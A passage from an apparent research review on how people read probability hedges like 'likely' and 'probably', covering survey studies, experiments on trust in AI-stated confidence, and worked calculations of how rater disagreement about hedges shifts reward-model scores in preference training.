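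The position of the official range may also matter. The directive places "unlikely" and "likely" at equal distances from 50%, but people usually place "unlikely" further from 50% than "likely". When Wintle's team asked people about the words on their own, "unlikely" averaged 22%, close to the lower edge of its official range.

Defining a word's numerical meaning also doesn't remove its negative tone. Kent noticed that a writer who calls a 30% chance "improbable" sounds more dismissive than intended. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues measured this effect in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (2025). In one experiment, 481 British residents took "unlikely" to mean 24% on average and "there is a small possibility" to mean 19%. When asked to complete a forecast with a reason, 97% of those who saw "unlikely" chose a reason the event would not happen, compared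 with 20% of those who saw "a small possibility". Participants were also more likely to think that a scientist was disagreeing with other scientists when the scientist said "unlikely" (48%) than when the scientist said "a small possibility" (22%).

A table of definitions would therefore not stop raters from marking an answer down because "unlikely" makes it sound disputed.

### Tests of the climate panel's scale

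Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, gave 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report. Some saw the probability words alone, some could also consult the panel's table of definitions, and the rest saw a numerical range beside each term. Best estimates fell outside the official ranges 53% of the time when the sentences contained no numbers and 41% of the time when they did.

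The numbers also moved readings away from the middle of the scale. The median for "very likely" rose from 86% to 90%, and the median for "very unlikely" fell from 33% to 17%, still above the official limit of 10%. The results for the negative terms need some caution because half the sentences containing them also contained "not". One sentence described it as very unlikely that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent", and a reader who lost track of the negatives would have given a high number.

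According to Verma, Howgego and Padma, Budescu and other colleagues repeated the comparison with more than 10,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages. Wintle and colleagues report that the average overlap with the official ranges rose from 18.5% to 33.6% when the sentence included the numbers. People who had only a link to the table opened it about one time in eight. According to a summary from Fordham University, the numbers also brought readings in different countries and languages closer together, which is relevant to companies with raters in many countries.

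Agreement was much lower than in the test of Directive 203. The climate panel's overlapping ranges and narrow definitions of the extreme terms probably contributed. Readers' views on climate may also have mattered, since interpretations in the 24-country study varied with ideology and beliefs about climate change.

### Scales built from readers' own usage

Ho and colleagues tried to fit the definitions to readers' interpretations. They averaged people's membership functions, the curves that show how well a phrase fits each probability, and set the boundary between two neighbouring phrases where the averaged curves crossed. From American readers' answers, they set "likely" at 40–75% and "very likely" at 75–100%. The new ranges contained 50% of British readers' best estimates and 45% of Australians', compared with 27% and 25% for the official scale. Part of the improvement comes from wider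 ranges, since the new "very likely" covers 25 percentage points and the official one only 10.

The same method did better with intelligence analysts. A scale built from the answers of 34 Canadian analysts captured 79% of the readings of 27 British analysts, while the official US and British scales captured 53% and 56%. For most phrases, the British analysts' readings fitted the American scale better than their own country's. The samples are small, but they suggest that an official definition does not by itself change how professionals use a word. Among the public, even a scale designed around ordinary usage missed at least half of the readings, which shows how limited any shared scale is.

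### Numbers without the words

Mandel and Irwin compared three ways of stating a probability: a word, a numerical range, or both. Each of their 1,202 participants in Canada and the United States read a forecast, in one of these formats, about whether half of a group of displaced civilians would survive. Both formats with numbers produced better agreement with NATO's scale than the word alone, but the combination was no better than the range by itself, so writers who give a range might not need the word.

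People also interpret numerical ranges differently. Dhami and Mandel (2022), in *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, review evidence that some people treat every value in a range as equally probable, others favour the middle, and a few take the upper limit as the correct figure. Dhami and Mandel recommend precise numbers where the decision matters and the evidence supports them. If a chatbot wrote "about 70%", raters would have much less to interpret, though they could still dislike or doubt the number.

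### Translating between two people's vocabularies

People who follow an official scale have to give up their own use of a word. Karelitz and Budescu (2004), in *You say "probable" and I say "likely"*, explored ways to let people keep their own usage by converting a forecaster's phrase into the phrase the recipient would use.

Suppose Ana writes forecasts and Ben reads them. Each first lists the phrases they normally use and rates how well each phrase fits a series of probabilities, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Some of their ratings might look like this:

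| Probability | Ana's "likely" | Ben's "likely" | Ben's "very likely" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 70% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 80% | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.6 |

A program then looks for Ben's closest match to Ana's "likely", for example by adding up the differences between their ratings, ignoring the signs. The total is 0.8 + 0 + 0.8 + 0.5 = 2.1 for Ben's "likely" and 0.1 + 0.1 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.3 for his "very likely". So when Ana writes "likely", the program shows Ben "very likely", and he understands roughly what she meant.

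The method needs ratings from everyone involved. Ho's analysts each gave 88 ratings, 11 for each of eight phrases. A company could reasonably ask that of a few hundred raters, but hardly of every chatbot user. Ratings of isolated words also can't capture how a reading shifts with the subject. And if raters saw different words for the same answer, the company would have to record the probability behind them. Otherwise, the reward model would treat Ana's "likely" and Ben's "very likely" as two different claims.

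### Teaching raters a scale that users never see

Raters are easier to reach than the public. A company can print the definition beside every hedge on the labelling screen. Wintle's results suggest this would work far better than a table in the instructions. The company can also test raters and correct them over several weeks, which none of these short experiments included. Training has limits, though. Even weather forecasters, who have an official definition of "chance", read the word differently outside rain forecasts.

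The people who use the finished chatbot never see the definition. Suppose a company adopts the climate panel's scale and trains its raters to reward "very likely" only for claims with a probability above 90%. The raters' measured agreement would improve, and the chatbot would learn to use the phrase as they do. But users would still read "very likely" in their own ways, so they would understand the chatbot no better. In the Illinois experiment, a quarter of participants put the phrase below 70%. Users might even understand the chatbot less well than before, because untrained raters, on average, read the phrase as the public does.

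Basing the definitions on users' own readings, as Ho and colleagues did, would keep trained raters' readings close to the average user's, though many users would still misread the chatbot. Printing the numerical probability in the answer would give users the same information as the raters.

In Wintle's experiment, nearly one in five of the readers' best estimates fell outside a range printed in the same sentence as the hedge. Researchers who define a hedge so that they can tell differing readings of it from dislike of it would therefore still have to ask each rater what probability they took it to mean.

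## Experiments on how people act on an AI's hedges

Someone can read "probably" as 70% and still not act on it because they want to be more certain first. Surveys of how people interpret hedging words don't measure this, so several research teams have shown people answers from an AI and recorded whether they relied on them.

### A trivia game with the answers hidden

Zhou and colleagues asked 25 people in the United States to imagine playing a trivia game with an AI called Marvin. Each player saw 106 questions about national capitals. The researchers chose the hardest questions from an online quiz site so that players would have to base their choices on Marvin's wording rather than their own knowledge. After each question, players saw only the opening of Marvin's answer, such as "I think it's...", and chose either to rely on Marvin or to look the answer up later.

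Players relied on answers with strengtheners, such as "I'm certain", 89% of the time, on plain statements 86% and on hedges about 10%. People therefore treat "It's Nouakchott" almost the same as "I'm certain it's Nouakchott", so leaving out the hedge doesn't make an answer neutral. Players disagreed about moderate hedges, as this selection of openings shows.

| Opening of the answer | Players who relied on it |
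|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "Maybe it's" | 16% |
| "It is possible it's" | 20% |
| "It is probable it's" | 24% |
| "I think it's" | 44% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I believe it's" | 64% |
| "It is likely it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

With 25 players, each person accounts for 4 percentage points, so the exact order of the phrases means little. The gap between "I think it's" and "I believe it's" is five people.

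The figures for "likely" and "probable" are harder to explain by readings alone. Of the 25 players, 17 relied on "likely" and only six on "probable". In Kucharski's survey, about nine people in ten put each of these words at 60% or higher. If the players read them the same way and relied on anything more likely right than wrong, nearly all of them would have relied on both. Some players may have wanted more than 60% before they would trust an answer, or may have discounted Marvin's words because they came from an AI. The stilted phrase "it is probable it's" may also have put people off. A reliance rate depends on both how a person reads a hedge and how much confidence that person demands, so it can't show by itself that two people understood the hedge differently.

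### Points and feedback

Zhou and colleagues then ran three versions of the game with feedback, each with 25 new players and 50 rounds. Players now saw Marvin's whole answer, made their choice and learned how it turned out. They also scored points, which didn't affect their pay.

| Player's choice | Marvin is right | Marvin is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rely on Marvin | +1 | −1 |
| Look it up | 0 | 0 |

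The scoring sets a sensible cutoff. If a player thinks an answer has probability p of being right, relying on it earns on average

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1 points.

The expected gain from relying on an answer is positive whenever p is above 50%. A player who reads "likely" as 70% expects to gain an average of 0.4 points per question by relying on the answer. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong, so a player who always relied on them would finish with zero points, the same as one who always looked the answer up.

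In the version that Zhou and colleagues call calibrated, Marvin used strengtheners only for right answers and hedges only for wrong ones. In the early rounds, players relied on 94% of answers with strengtheners and 7% of those with hedges. After 20 rounds, they relied on 99% and about 1%. Overall, 97% of their decisions were correct. These figures somewhat overstate how well players did, because the researchers dropped the worst-scoring fifth to exclude people who weren't trying. The task was also easier than interpreting a real chatbot, because Marvin's hedges always meant the answer was wrong, whereas an answer that a well-calibrated chatbot marks "probably" should usually be right.

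In the overconfident version, Marvin gave five wrong answers with strengtheners during the first 20 rounds, for example "I'm sure the capital of Vanuatu is Luganville". Players relied on 73% of these. They made the right choice 76% of the time in those 20 rounds and 86% in the 30 calibrated rounds that followed, so they never caught up with players of the calibrated version. When Marvin instead hedged five right answers, players did worse at first (66%) but recovered fully (98%).

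The confident mistakes also affected how players treated hedges. Every hedged answer was wrong in the overconfident game too, but players relied on hedged answers 9% of the time, compared with 3% in what Zhou and colleagues call the control setting. The 3% probably comes from the calibrated game, because the rate in the original game without feedback was 9.5%. If so, the confident mistakes kept players from learning, as players in the calibrated game had, that Marvin's hedges always meant a wrong answer, but didn't make them trust hedges more than players who got no feedback. The difference is only six percentage points in groups of 25, so the result needs to be replicated.

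### The same phrase from different AIs

In *REL-A.I*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) used the game to test whether people rely on the same phrase differently in different settings. Each of their three experiments had 50 new participants, who each made 60 or 90 decisions. Players again saw only the openings of the answers.

Each person played with two or more AI agents, and the researchers compared that person's reliance on each agent. People differ so much in how they read hedges that comparing separate groups would take many participants. Suppose that individual reliance rates on moderate hedges have a standard deviation of 30 points and that a change in the agent shifts everyone by 5 points. Researchers would need about 565 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the shift at the 5% significance level. If each person plays with both agents, the stable differences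 between people cancel out, and a much smaller sample is enough.

In the experiment on greetings, two agents used the same phrases, but one began half its answers with a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!". People rated the friendly agent as much warmer, but their reliance rose by less than 2 percentage points on average. Reliance differed by about 30% depending on how competent people thought the greeting agent was. This is a correlation between people's perceptions and their reliance, so it doesn't show that a greeting can raise reliance by 30%.

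The agent's usual level of confidence had a larger effect. The confident agent mixed moderate hedges with strengtheners, and the unconfident agent mixed the same moderate hedges with outright hedges. People relied on the moderate hedges 57% of the time when they came from the unconfident agent and 52% when they came from the confident one. (The paper's text gives 54% and 49%, but the gap is the same.) For "I'm pretty sure it's", the increase was about 20%. This is likely because "I'm pretty sure" is the most confident phrase the unconfident agent uses and the least confident one the confident agent uses.

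Although people trusted the unconfident agent's moderate hedges more, they thought less of the agent itself. They rated its competence at 2.45 out of 5, compared with 3.35 for the confident agent, and 40% were willing to work with it again, compared with 74%. Labeling an answer is more like judging whether to work with an agent again than deciding whether to rely on one answer, so a low score for a hedged answer doesn't show that the rater read the hedge as a low probability.

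In the third experiment, the agents answered questions on five subjects. People relied on moderate hedges about 59% of the time in mathematics and 50% in law, and on outright hedges 15% and 7% of the time. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this is because people still think of computers as good at calculation. If so, people trust a hedge more where they already expect the answer to be right, as with the base-rate effect in the surveys. The questions also differed between subjects, so their difficulty may have played a part.

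### How listeners learn a speaker's vocabulary

Linguists have studied how such shifts arise between people. In *I know what you're probably going to say* (Schuster and Degen, 2020), listeners interpret a word by considering what else the speaker could have said. Suppose Anna says "might" for any probability above 10%, "probably" above 60% and "almost certainly" above 90%. When she says "it will probably snow", she most likely means between 60% and 90%, because above that she would have said "almost certainly". Bill's thresholds for "probably" and "almost certainly" are 75% and 95%, so his "probably" means 75% to 95%. Carla has the same thresholds as Bill but avoids saying "almost certainly", so her "probably" can mean 75% to 100%. A listener therefore has to learn both what a speaker's words mean and which words the speaker avoids.

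Schuster and Degen turn this into a formula. If all probabilities are equally likely beforehand, a word with threshold θ narrows the possibilities to a range of width 1 − θ. Whenever the true probability is above θ, the speaker favours the word in proportion to

(1 / (1 − θ))^λ × e^(−λ × cost)

Here, the cost is the speaker's reluctance to use the word, and λ measures how strongly the speaker prefers the best available word. Schuster and Degen estimated λ at about 2.2 from their data. If Anna sees an 80% chance of snow and is equally willing to use either word, she should say "probably" about six times as often as "might", since (0.9 / 0.4)^2.2 ≈ 6.

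Listeners revise their beliefs about a speaker with each sentence they hear. Suppose a listener thinks a new speaker is equally likely to be confident or cautious, and that a confident speaker is four times as likely as a cautious one to say "probably" about a 60% chance. After the speaker has done this three times, the odds that the speaker is confident are 4³ to 1, or 64 to 1.

Schuster and Degen used pictures of a gumball machine, where the share of blue gumballs gives the probability of getting a blue one. They first asked 420 people which phrases they expected an adult to use when describing the machine to a child who couldn't see it. When 60% of the gumballs were blue, people were divided between "you might get a blue one" and "you'll probably get a blue one". One participant expected "probably" only above 75%, while another expected it at any share above 50%.

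The researchers then showed 80 new people 20 short scenes, each with a video of a real speaker. Half the participants saw a cautious speaker, who said "might" when 60% of the gumballs in a machine were the right colour. The others saw a confident speaker, who said "probably" in the same case. Afterwards, participants who had seen the cautious speaker thought that speaker was more likely to say "might" at 60%, while those who had seen the confident speaker thought "probably" was more likely.

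A second experiment, with 80 people, showed that how often each speaker used each word could not fully explain the difference in participants' expectations. Both speakers used the two words equally often over 25 scenes, and the expectations still differed. In a third experiment, people's interpretations of the words changed as well. The formula fitted best when Schuster and Degen let listeners revise their beliefs about both the speaker's thresholds and preferences.

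Raters may not be able to do the same, even though 25 answers is a small part of a day's work. The participants could see the gumballs, so each scene showed them a word together with the probability it stood for. A rater who reads "it probably opened in 1869" sees only the word.

Raters may also read answers from several models in turn. In *Speaker-specific adaptation to variable use of uncertainty expressions*, Schuster and Degen had participants watch a cautious and a confident speaker one after the other, and on average participants formed different expectations of the two. In *Working memory updating modulates adaptation to speaker-specific use of uncertainty expressions*, Schuster, Mayn and Demberg (2023) reanalysed the data person by person and found that most participants had much the same expectations of both speakers. A smaller group had different expectations of each speaker and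 accounted for much of the average effect.

In two further experiments, Schuster and colleagues found that people who did better on a memory test, which involved keeping track of the latest word in several categories at once, also distinguished better between the speakers. Scores on tests of reasoning style, reading experience and emotion recognition didn't predict how well people did this. The two speakers had different faces and voices, and participants saw each one's scenes in a single block. Raters who compare unlabelled text from several models have far fewer cues to tell the models apart.

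### Learning from mistakes

People can learn to correct for an AI's stated confidence if they find out when it is wrong. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) gave 200 people 50 rounds of a game in which an AI judged which colour of dots was more common on a screen and stated its confidence as a percentage. Participants decided whether the AI was right and immediately learned the answer. The two colours were equally common, so participants could do well only by learning how the AI's stated confidence related to its accuracy.

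One group of participants had an overconfident AI, whose answers at 75% confidence were about as likely to be wrong as right. They judged 55% of answers correctly in the first ten rounds and 87% in the last ten. A second group, with an underconfident AI, improved from 62% to 88%. A third group had an AI that was right more often when it stated low confidence than when it stated high confidence. This group improved only from 42% to 69%, and 44% of its members never reached a reliable level of accuracy.

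From these choices, Li and Steyvers estimated what people had believed at the start. They modelled each person's belief, v, that an answer is right as a function of the stated confidence, c:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

The number b is a person's general trust in the AI, and w is how much attention they pay to its confidence. At c = 50%, the last term is zero, so only b matters. The average starting value of b was 0.60, so people took a stated 50% to mean about 65%. Even a numerical confidence level therefore has no fixed meaning to people when it comes from an unfamiliar AI. After each round, b and w changed in proportion to the error, the difference between v and the actual outcome. In this model, the starting values would never change without feedback, because there would be no error to learn from.

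The percentages were unusually informative, and someone who used them perfectly would have been right 97% of the time. People would presumably learn more slowly from a real chatbot, whose "probably" is a less reliable sign of whether an answer is right.

### When people see the whole answer

In the first trivia game and in Rel-A.I., players had little information besides the hedge. Two studies from 2026 tested hedges and confidence labels in fuller exchanges.

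*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) used recordings of a puzzle in which a person describes pieces and an AI, GPT-4.1, picks and places them. The person sees the target pattern but not the pieces, so a vague instruction such as "the pink one" can easily go wrong. The researchers asked 210 people in Britain to take the person's place, judge each of the AI's moves and say whether they would accept it, undo it, ask for an explanation or give a clearer instruction. The AI had picked the right piece only 36% of the time.

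Five groups of about 42 people judged the same moves with different information. One group saw the AI's original messages and accepted 78% of wrong moves and 79% of right ones, so the messages didn't help them tell the two apart. A second group also saw a precise description of the piece the AI had chosen, and acceptance of wrong moves fell to 57%. A third group saw these descriptions too, but the researchers had added hedges to about half the wrong moves and none of the right ones. People accepted 34% of the hedged moves, compared with 59% when the same messages had no hedge. Acceptance of right moves fell only from 79% to 74%.

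The hedge changed how confident the AI seemed far more than it changed what people believed. On those wrong moves, people's ratings of the AI's apparent confidence fell by 50 points out of 100, but their estimates of the chance that the piece was right fell by only 17, from 63 to 46. A person's reading of a hedge therefore includes both how confident they think the AI is and how likely they think the claim is to be true. Surveys that ask what the writer had in mind measure the first, but a rater's choice could depend on either.

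The researchers could place the hedges so well only because they knew the right answers. For another group, they put the hedges where GPT-4.1's own estimates showed the most uncertainty. Of the 42 hedged moves, 29 (69%) were wrong, barely more than the 64% of all moves that were wrong, so the hedges carried little information. People still treated them as a reason for caution. Acceptance of hedged moves fell from 87% to 49% when the move was right and from 57% to 41% when it was wrong, although Poelitz and colleagues didn't test the first drop for significance, and the second could be due to chance. Participants were also judging recordings, and their choices had no effect on the puzzle.

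In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) found much weaker effects. In June 2025, they showed each of 5,151 American AI users one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine. Some screenshots marked the answer as high or low confidence, using a text label, a speech bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a sentence such as "Plant experts agree". On average, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers 3.77 on a five-point scale and that of low-confidence answers 3.62. The difference is about a sixth of a standard deviation, and it didn't vary significantly between the four formats.

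Once people learned whether the answer was right, its correctness affected their trust far more than anything else, and the type of indicator no longer had an effect. Wrong answers lowered trust more when they had been marked high-confidence.

The small effect may partly reflect confusion over what AI confidence means. Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight AI users. Some thought a percentage was the chance that the answer was right, some thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, and others thought it was the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked its work. Several switched between meanings during the interview. If raters do the same with hedges, a survey that asks everyone for a percentage would record quite different ideas on a single scale.

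### Raters with many models and no feedback

The screenshot experiment resembles rating work in some ways, since participants read a full answer and scored it without knowing whether it was right. Its results suggest that a hedge may matter much less to raters than the trivia game indicates, but each participant saw only one answer. A rater comparing "it opened in 1869" with "it probably opened in 1869" will almost certainly notice the hedge, and when two answers are otherwise alike, even a slight preference can decide the label.

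Raters who never learn whether an answer was right can't work out how often a given model's answers are correct when they're hedged with "probably". They have to rely on how they already understood the word, adjusted by what they know about the subject. Weeks of practice may make them faster without bringing their readings of the word closer to the model's accuracy or to one another's.

Even without feedback, annotators can pick up how confident the surrounding answers sound. If the contrast effect in Rel-A.I. carries over to annotation, "I think it's 1869" will seem weaker in a batch of confident answers than in a batch of doubtful ones. The label would then depend partly on which other models the company included that day, and a reward model given one preference pair at a time has no information about the rest of the batch. A company could test for this by placing the same pairs in confident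 and doubtful batches and comparing the votes.

Feedback would help raters where questions have clear answers. After each label, the screen could show whether the hedged claim was true, and the results of Li and Steyvers suggest that raters could learn a good deal within 50 examples. They would do best with one model at a time, since most people struggled to keep even two speakers apart. What they learned would go out of date, because training on their labels changes how often the model writes "probably" and how often it is right when it does.

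Even if people read hedges more accurately, their preference labels might not change much. Players in the trivia game relied almost equally on plain statements and strengtheners (expressions of certainty), but a reward model tested by Zhou and colleagues scored plain statements well above strengtheners. People's willingness to act on an answer evidently doesn't determine its score.

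## A worked calculation of what differing readings do to a reward

Raters who read "probably" differently can change a hedged answer's score even if none of them dislikes hedges. Two worked examples show how, using assumed numbers chosen to be plausible given the survey results. Some of the conclusions depend on those numbers.

### Pooling two groups of raters

In this example, raters compare "It probably opened in 1869" with "It opened in 1869". Half of them take "probably" to mean about 85% and like the hedged answer for its care. The other half take it to mean about 60% and find the hedged answer too weak to be useful. Each group's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, and the hedged answer's reward minus the unhedged answer's is +2 in the first group and −1 in the second. Both groups supply the same large number of labels, and the dataset doesn't record who gave each label.

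With these gaps, 88.1% of the first group's labels and 26.9% of the second group's favour the hedged answer. The pooled share is

(88.1% + 26.9%) / 2 = 57.5%

A single reward model fits these labels best with a gap of ln(0.575/0.425), or about 0.30. The average of the two groups' gaps is 0.50, so pooling the labels shrinks the gap by 40%.

The gap shrinks because the logistic curve flattens as it approaches 100%. Raising a gap from 0 to 1 adds 23 percentage points to the predicted share of votes, but raising it from 1 to 2 adds only 15. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an approximation that shows what the loss depends on:

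pooled share ≈ logistic(m) + ½ × logistic″(m) × V

Here m is the average gap, V is the variance of the gaps between raters, and logistic″ is the second derivative of the curve, which is negative when m is positive. With m = 0.5 and V = 2.25, the formula gives about 56%, compared with 62% if all raters had a gap of 0.5. The formula overstates the drop a little, but the vote does move closer to an even split as raters differ more.

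*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) uses the term "mythical user" for the person such a reward model describes. In this example, the mythical user mildly prefers the hedged answer, which is true of nobody in either group. If the gaps were +5 and −5, the fitted gap would be 0, the same as if every rater were indifferent. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) gives a toy example in which a model that assumes a single rater fits neither of two raters with strong, opposing preferences.

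When the two groups are the same size, the stronger preference determines the sign of both the average gap and the fitted gap, so pooling can't reverse it. Pooling can reverse the sign when the groups differ in size. Suppose 30% of raters have a gap of +4 for the hedged answer and 70% have a gap of −1. The average gap is 0.50, but only 48.3% of labels favour the hedged answer, so the fitted gap is −0.07.

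### Random mistakes

Careless labelling shrinks gaps too. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, model it as a fixed probability ε, below one half, that a label comes out reversed. If a share p of careful labels would favour the hedged answer, the observed share is

(1 − ε) × p + ε × (1 − p)

| Raters | Average gap | Labels for the hedged answer | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
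| All have a gap of +0.5 | 0.50 | 62.2% | 0.50 |
| All have a gap of +0.5, 20% of labels flipped | 0.50 | 57.3% | 0.30 |
| Half have +2, half have −1 | 0.50 | 57.5% | 0.30 |
| 30% have +4, 70% have −1 | 0.50 | 48.3% | −0.07 |

Random flips produce almost the same vote as the two equal groups, but they can't move the share across 50%, so they never change which answer scores higher. Developers can also correct for them if they know the flip rate, ε, using a training loss from Chowdhury and colleagues that removes the bias. With this loss, the upper limit on the error grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε). At 20% flips, developers would need about 2.8 times as many labels to bring that limit back down. The same correction would do harm if applied to the 30–70 split, because it would treat a fifth of the labels as mistakes when none are, moving the fitted gap from −0.07 to −0.11.

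Random noise largely averages out with enough data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes an experiment in which noise changed about a third of 300,000 labels. The scaling trend that the theory predicts still appeared, though less cleanly.

Mistakes linked to a feature of the answers don't average out in this way. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, simulated both random and feature-linked mistakes and measured the angle between the true direction of preference and the learned one. Ordinary DPO was off by 0.38 radians when labels were flipped at random and by 0.59 when the flips were tied to an irrelevant feature. Correcting for the overall flip rate barely changed either angle. A hedge is a feature of this kind, because a rater who reads "probably" as 60% will tend to vote against any answer that contains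 it.

A second round of labels from the same raters would help here too. With the two equal groups, 42% of raters would choose the hedged answer both times, since (0.881² + 0.269²)/2 = 0.42, compared with 33% with random flips. Shirali and colleagues prove that no number of anonymous labels can reveal the ranking by average reward, and they use pairs of labels from the same person to estimate how much raters differ. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that identifying the groups themselves would require raters to rank three or more answers at a time.

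### When pooling preserves the ranking

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything, such as a rater's own reading of "probably", that affects a label but isn't in the reward model's input. They prove that a reward model trained on pooled labels ranks answers by their Borda count, the average share of votes an answer wins against the alternatives. This ranking matches the raters' average preferences if individual differences are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) sets out a stricter condition. If rater biases follow a standard logistic distribution for every pair of answers, pooled choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula exactly.

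Hedged answers probably don't meet either condition. In Kucharski's survey, readings of "might happen" varied nearly five times as much as readings of "about even". That removes the guarantee, but the ranking may still be right.

A Borda count also depends on which other answers are in the data. In Shirali and colleagues' example with two types of user, raising a third answer's share of the data from 2% to 4% swaps the order of the other two. The ranking of "probably 1869" against "1869" could also depend on how many answers in the dataset are "I don't know".

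Real reward models don't shrink gaps as much as the arithmetic implies. Zhang and colleagues found that trained models gave similar reward gaps to pairs that divided raters and pairs on which raters agreed, even when the models were trained on every label instead of majority votes. The arithmetic requires enough labels to measure the split on each pair. The datasets Zhang's team used had three to five labels per pair, so a reward model has to estimate the split from other pairs.

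Siththaranjan and colleagues' method, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of possible scores, described for example by a mean and a standard deviation. They tested it on a dataset in which some labels were for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The answers explained 89% of the variation in scores in the helpfulness data and 77% in the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were combined. The method could therefore flag hedged answers as divisive, but it wouldn't show whether raters read the hedge differently or had different tastes.

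### How disagreement alone can count against a hedge

The gaps of +2 and −1 were simply assumed. Another set of assumptions derives the preference from the readings themselves:

- The claim has an 80% chance of being right.
- Raters want accurate beliefs and have no feelings about hedges.
- An answer costs a rater the square of the difference between their reading and 0.8.
- Readings of "probably" average 0.70, with a standard deviation of 0.15.
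- Readings of the plain statement average 0.95, with a standard deviation of 0.05.

Call one rater's reading r, the average reading m and the true probability p. Then

(r − p)² = (r − m)² + 2(r − m)(m − p) + (m − p)²

Averaged over all raters, the middle term disappears, because readings above m cancel those below it. What remains is

average squared error = (mean reading − true probability)² + variance of readings

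| Answer | Error of the mean reading | Variance of readings | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Probably", standard deviation 0.15 | 0.0100 | 0.0225 | 0.0325 |
| Plain statement | 0.0225 | 0.0025 | 0.0250 |
| "Probably", standard deviation 0.10 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0200 |

The average reading of "probably" is closer to the truth than that of the plain statement, but the plain statement has a lower loss because raters agree about what it means. If developers based the reward on this loss, the overconfident sentence would score higher. Disagreement among raters can therefore penalize hedging even when no rater dislikes hedges. The hedged sentence would score higher if the standard deviation for "probably" fell below about 0.12.

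Hiring more raters would make the estimate of the hedge's error, 0.0325, more precise but would not reduce the error. Averaging the readings before calculating the error would reduce it to 0.0100, compared with 0.0225 for the plain statement. To do this, developers would have to ask raters for probabilities as well as preferences.

A standard deviation of 0.15 is high for "probably". With Kucharski's figures for "probable" and "likely", the penalties are about 0.0225 and 0.0155, so both hedges do better than the plain statement. *Variability in the interpretation of Dutch probability phrases* (Willems, Albers and Smeets, 2019), a Dutch survey, reports readings of the word for "probable" from 40% to 95%. Even if they were spread evenly over that range, the standard deviation would be only 0.16. A value of 0.15 suits expressions of belief better. If readings of "we believe" in the University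 of Illinois survey follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 0.15 and their penalty is 0.0245, almost the same as for the plain statement. The figures for the plain statement are less certain because they are based on words such as "certain", which Dutch respondents most often put at 95% to 100%.

The disagreement also changes the winner only when a claim's true probability is between 78.5% and 82.5%. Under the original assumptions, the plain statement wins above 78.5%. If raters agreed about "probably" as closely as they do about the plain statement, that threshold would be 82.5%. Outside this range, the disagreement lowers the hedged answer's score without changing which answer wins.

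The result also depends on using squared error. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead rewards a model by the logarithm of the probability a reader gives the true answer, which punishes confident mistakes more severely than squared error does. By that measure, the plain statement's penalty is at least 0.64. The hedge's penalty is 0.57 if half the raters read it as 55% and half as 85%, and 0.53 if they all read it as 70%. Disagreement still raises the hedge's penalty, but not above the plain statement's.

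### Votes instead of costs

Preference labels are votes, and the answer with the lower average penalty doesn't always win. If readings follow bell curves and each rater picks the answer they read as closer to 80%, about 57% of raters choose "probably", despite its higher average penalty. A rater who reads "probably" as 40% makes a very large error but has only one vote.

Disagreement produces a penalty only if the labels reflect how much better one answer is. Separate grades for each answer can capture this. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a model fitted to numerical ratings by least squares learns the average, so it would learn the average penalty. Votes can also capture it if accuracy only slightly sways each rater's choice, because a large error then changes the odds more than a small one.

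### Raters who check the answer

No rater knows that a claim has exactly an 80% chance of being right, but raters can look up the answer. A rater who checks the date and judges only correctness has no reason to prefer either sentence, since both give 1869.

A rater who also judges the confidence will prefer the plain statement when the claim is right and the hedged one when the claim is wrong. If 80% of such claims are right, plain statements will get about 80% of the votes. A reward model that can't distinguish right claims from wrong ones would then learn to score plain statements higher by ln 4, or about 1.4. This would happen even if every rater read "probably" as exactly 80%.

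Grades would avoid most of this problem. Measuring against the actual outcome raises the average squared error by 0.16 for both answers, so the difference between them stays at 0.0075. The difference between grades and votes matters for methods such as *RLHS* (2025), in which evaluators give feedback after seeing a simulated outcome instead of predicting one. Seeing the outcome can correct an evaluator misled by a confident tone, but simple votes would still favour plain statements whenever most claims are right.

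### Raters who don't reward accuracy

Some raters may prefer answers that sound sure. If each rater's reward equals the probability they read into the wording, "probably" earns 0.70 on average and the plain statement earns 0.95. These averages don't depend on how much raters disagree, so getting them to agree on the word would leave the gap unchanged.

Other raters may accept any answer that seems likely enough. If they require a probability above 75%, about 37% of them accept "probably" when the standard deviation of their readings is 0.15, and 31% when it is 0.10, so closer agreement lowers acceptance. If they require only 60%, closer agreement raises acceptance from 75% to 84%.

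Defining "probably" for raters would isolate the effect of disagreement only if the definition narrowed their readings without moving the average.

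## Hedged answers in human preference datasets

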